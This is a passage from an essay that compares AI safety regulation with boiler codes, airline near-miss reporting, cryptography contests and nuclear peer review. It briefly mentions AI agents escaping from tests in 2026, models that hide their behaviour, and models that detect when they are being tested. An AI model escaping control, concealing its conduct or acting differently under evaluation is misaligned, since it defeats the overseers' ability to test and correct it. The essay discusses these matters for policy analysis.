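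Engineers also had many boiler explosions to learn from. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, and each explosion killed people in only one place, so people in the rest of the country could study it. Ordinary AI products make mistakes often enough for people to learn from them in a similar way. But nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, and a theory about how to prevent one may remain as wrong as the hydrogen theory of boiler explosions without anyone finding out.

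This makes the airlines' use of near misses more relevant than the history of the boiler code. The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from tests in 2026 were something like near misses. Rivals could study what the agents had done, which safeguards had failed and how long it took anyone to notice. Airline near misses usually have the same causes as crashes, such as a confusing runway or a tired pilot. But researchers don't know whether today's escapes have the same causes as a future loss of control would, especially if more capable models learn to hide their behaviour.

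Anonymity would also be harder to arrange. A report about a wrong turn at an airport could have come from almost any of 45 airlines. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and a report describing an unreleased model with unusual abilities would often identify its developer. Labs would therefore need either stronger legal protection or more trust in one another than airlines do. The legal protection would have to exclude serious incidents, or a lab could use it to hide a disaster the public had a right to know about.

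Inspectors in 1852 also had a good test. A boiler that held water at one and a half times its normal pressure would probably hold steam at normal pressure, and an inspector's presence couldn't change how it performed. AI testers have no agreed safety margin, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A legal requirement to pass today's AI tests might therefore resemble the law of 1838 more than that of 1852, even with honest inspectors.

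Another difference is that AI models change substantially within months, while the basic design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s. Inspectors in 1852 were therefore testing a familiar machine. Even so, the first effective law came 22 years after the *Helen McGregor* exploded, and ASME published its boiler code 34 years after the society was founded.

The AES contest only partly supports the case for open-weight models. A good cipher stays secure even when an attacker knows exactly how it works, because its security depends on the key. Publishing the design helps defenders find mistakes and gives attackers little if there are none. An AI model's weights are different because an attacker can use the model itself, and a better model is more useful to them. The contest is a stronger precedent for publishing safeguards and letting outsiders attack them, as researchers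 did in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Heartbleed showed that somebody also has to pay those outsiders, or at least reward them.

The nuclear precedent fits AI least well on competition. AI labs share a reputation, as nuclear operators did, but they compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, while the operators had separate customers. A lab that discovers a rival's weakness in a confidential review might be tempted to exploit it, or to hire the people who could fix it. The labs also have no regulator like the NRC to back them up. If one lab ignored its peers' warnings, as Peach Bottom's owner did, the others could complain or stop sharing with it, but they couldn't shut it down.
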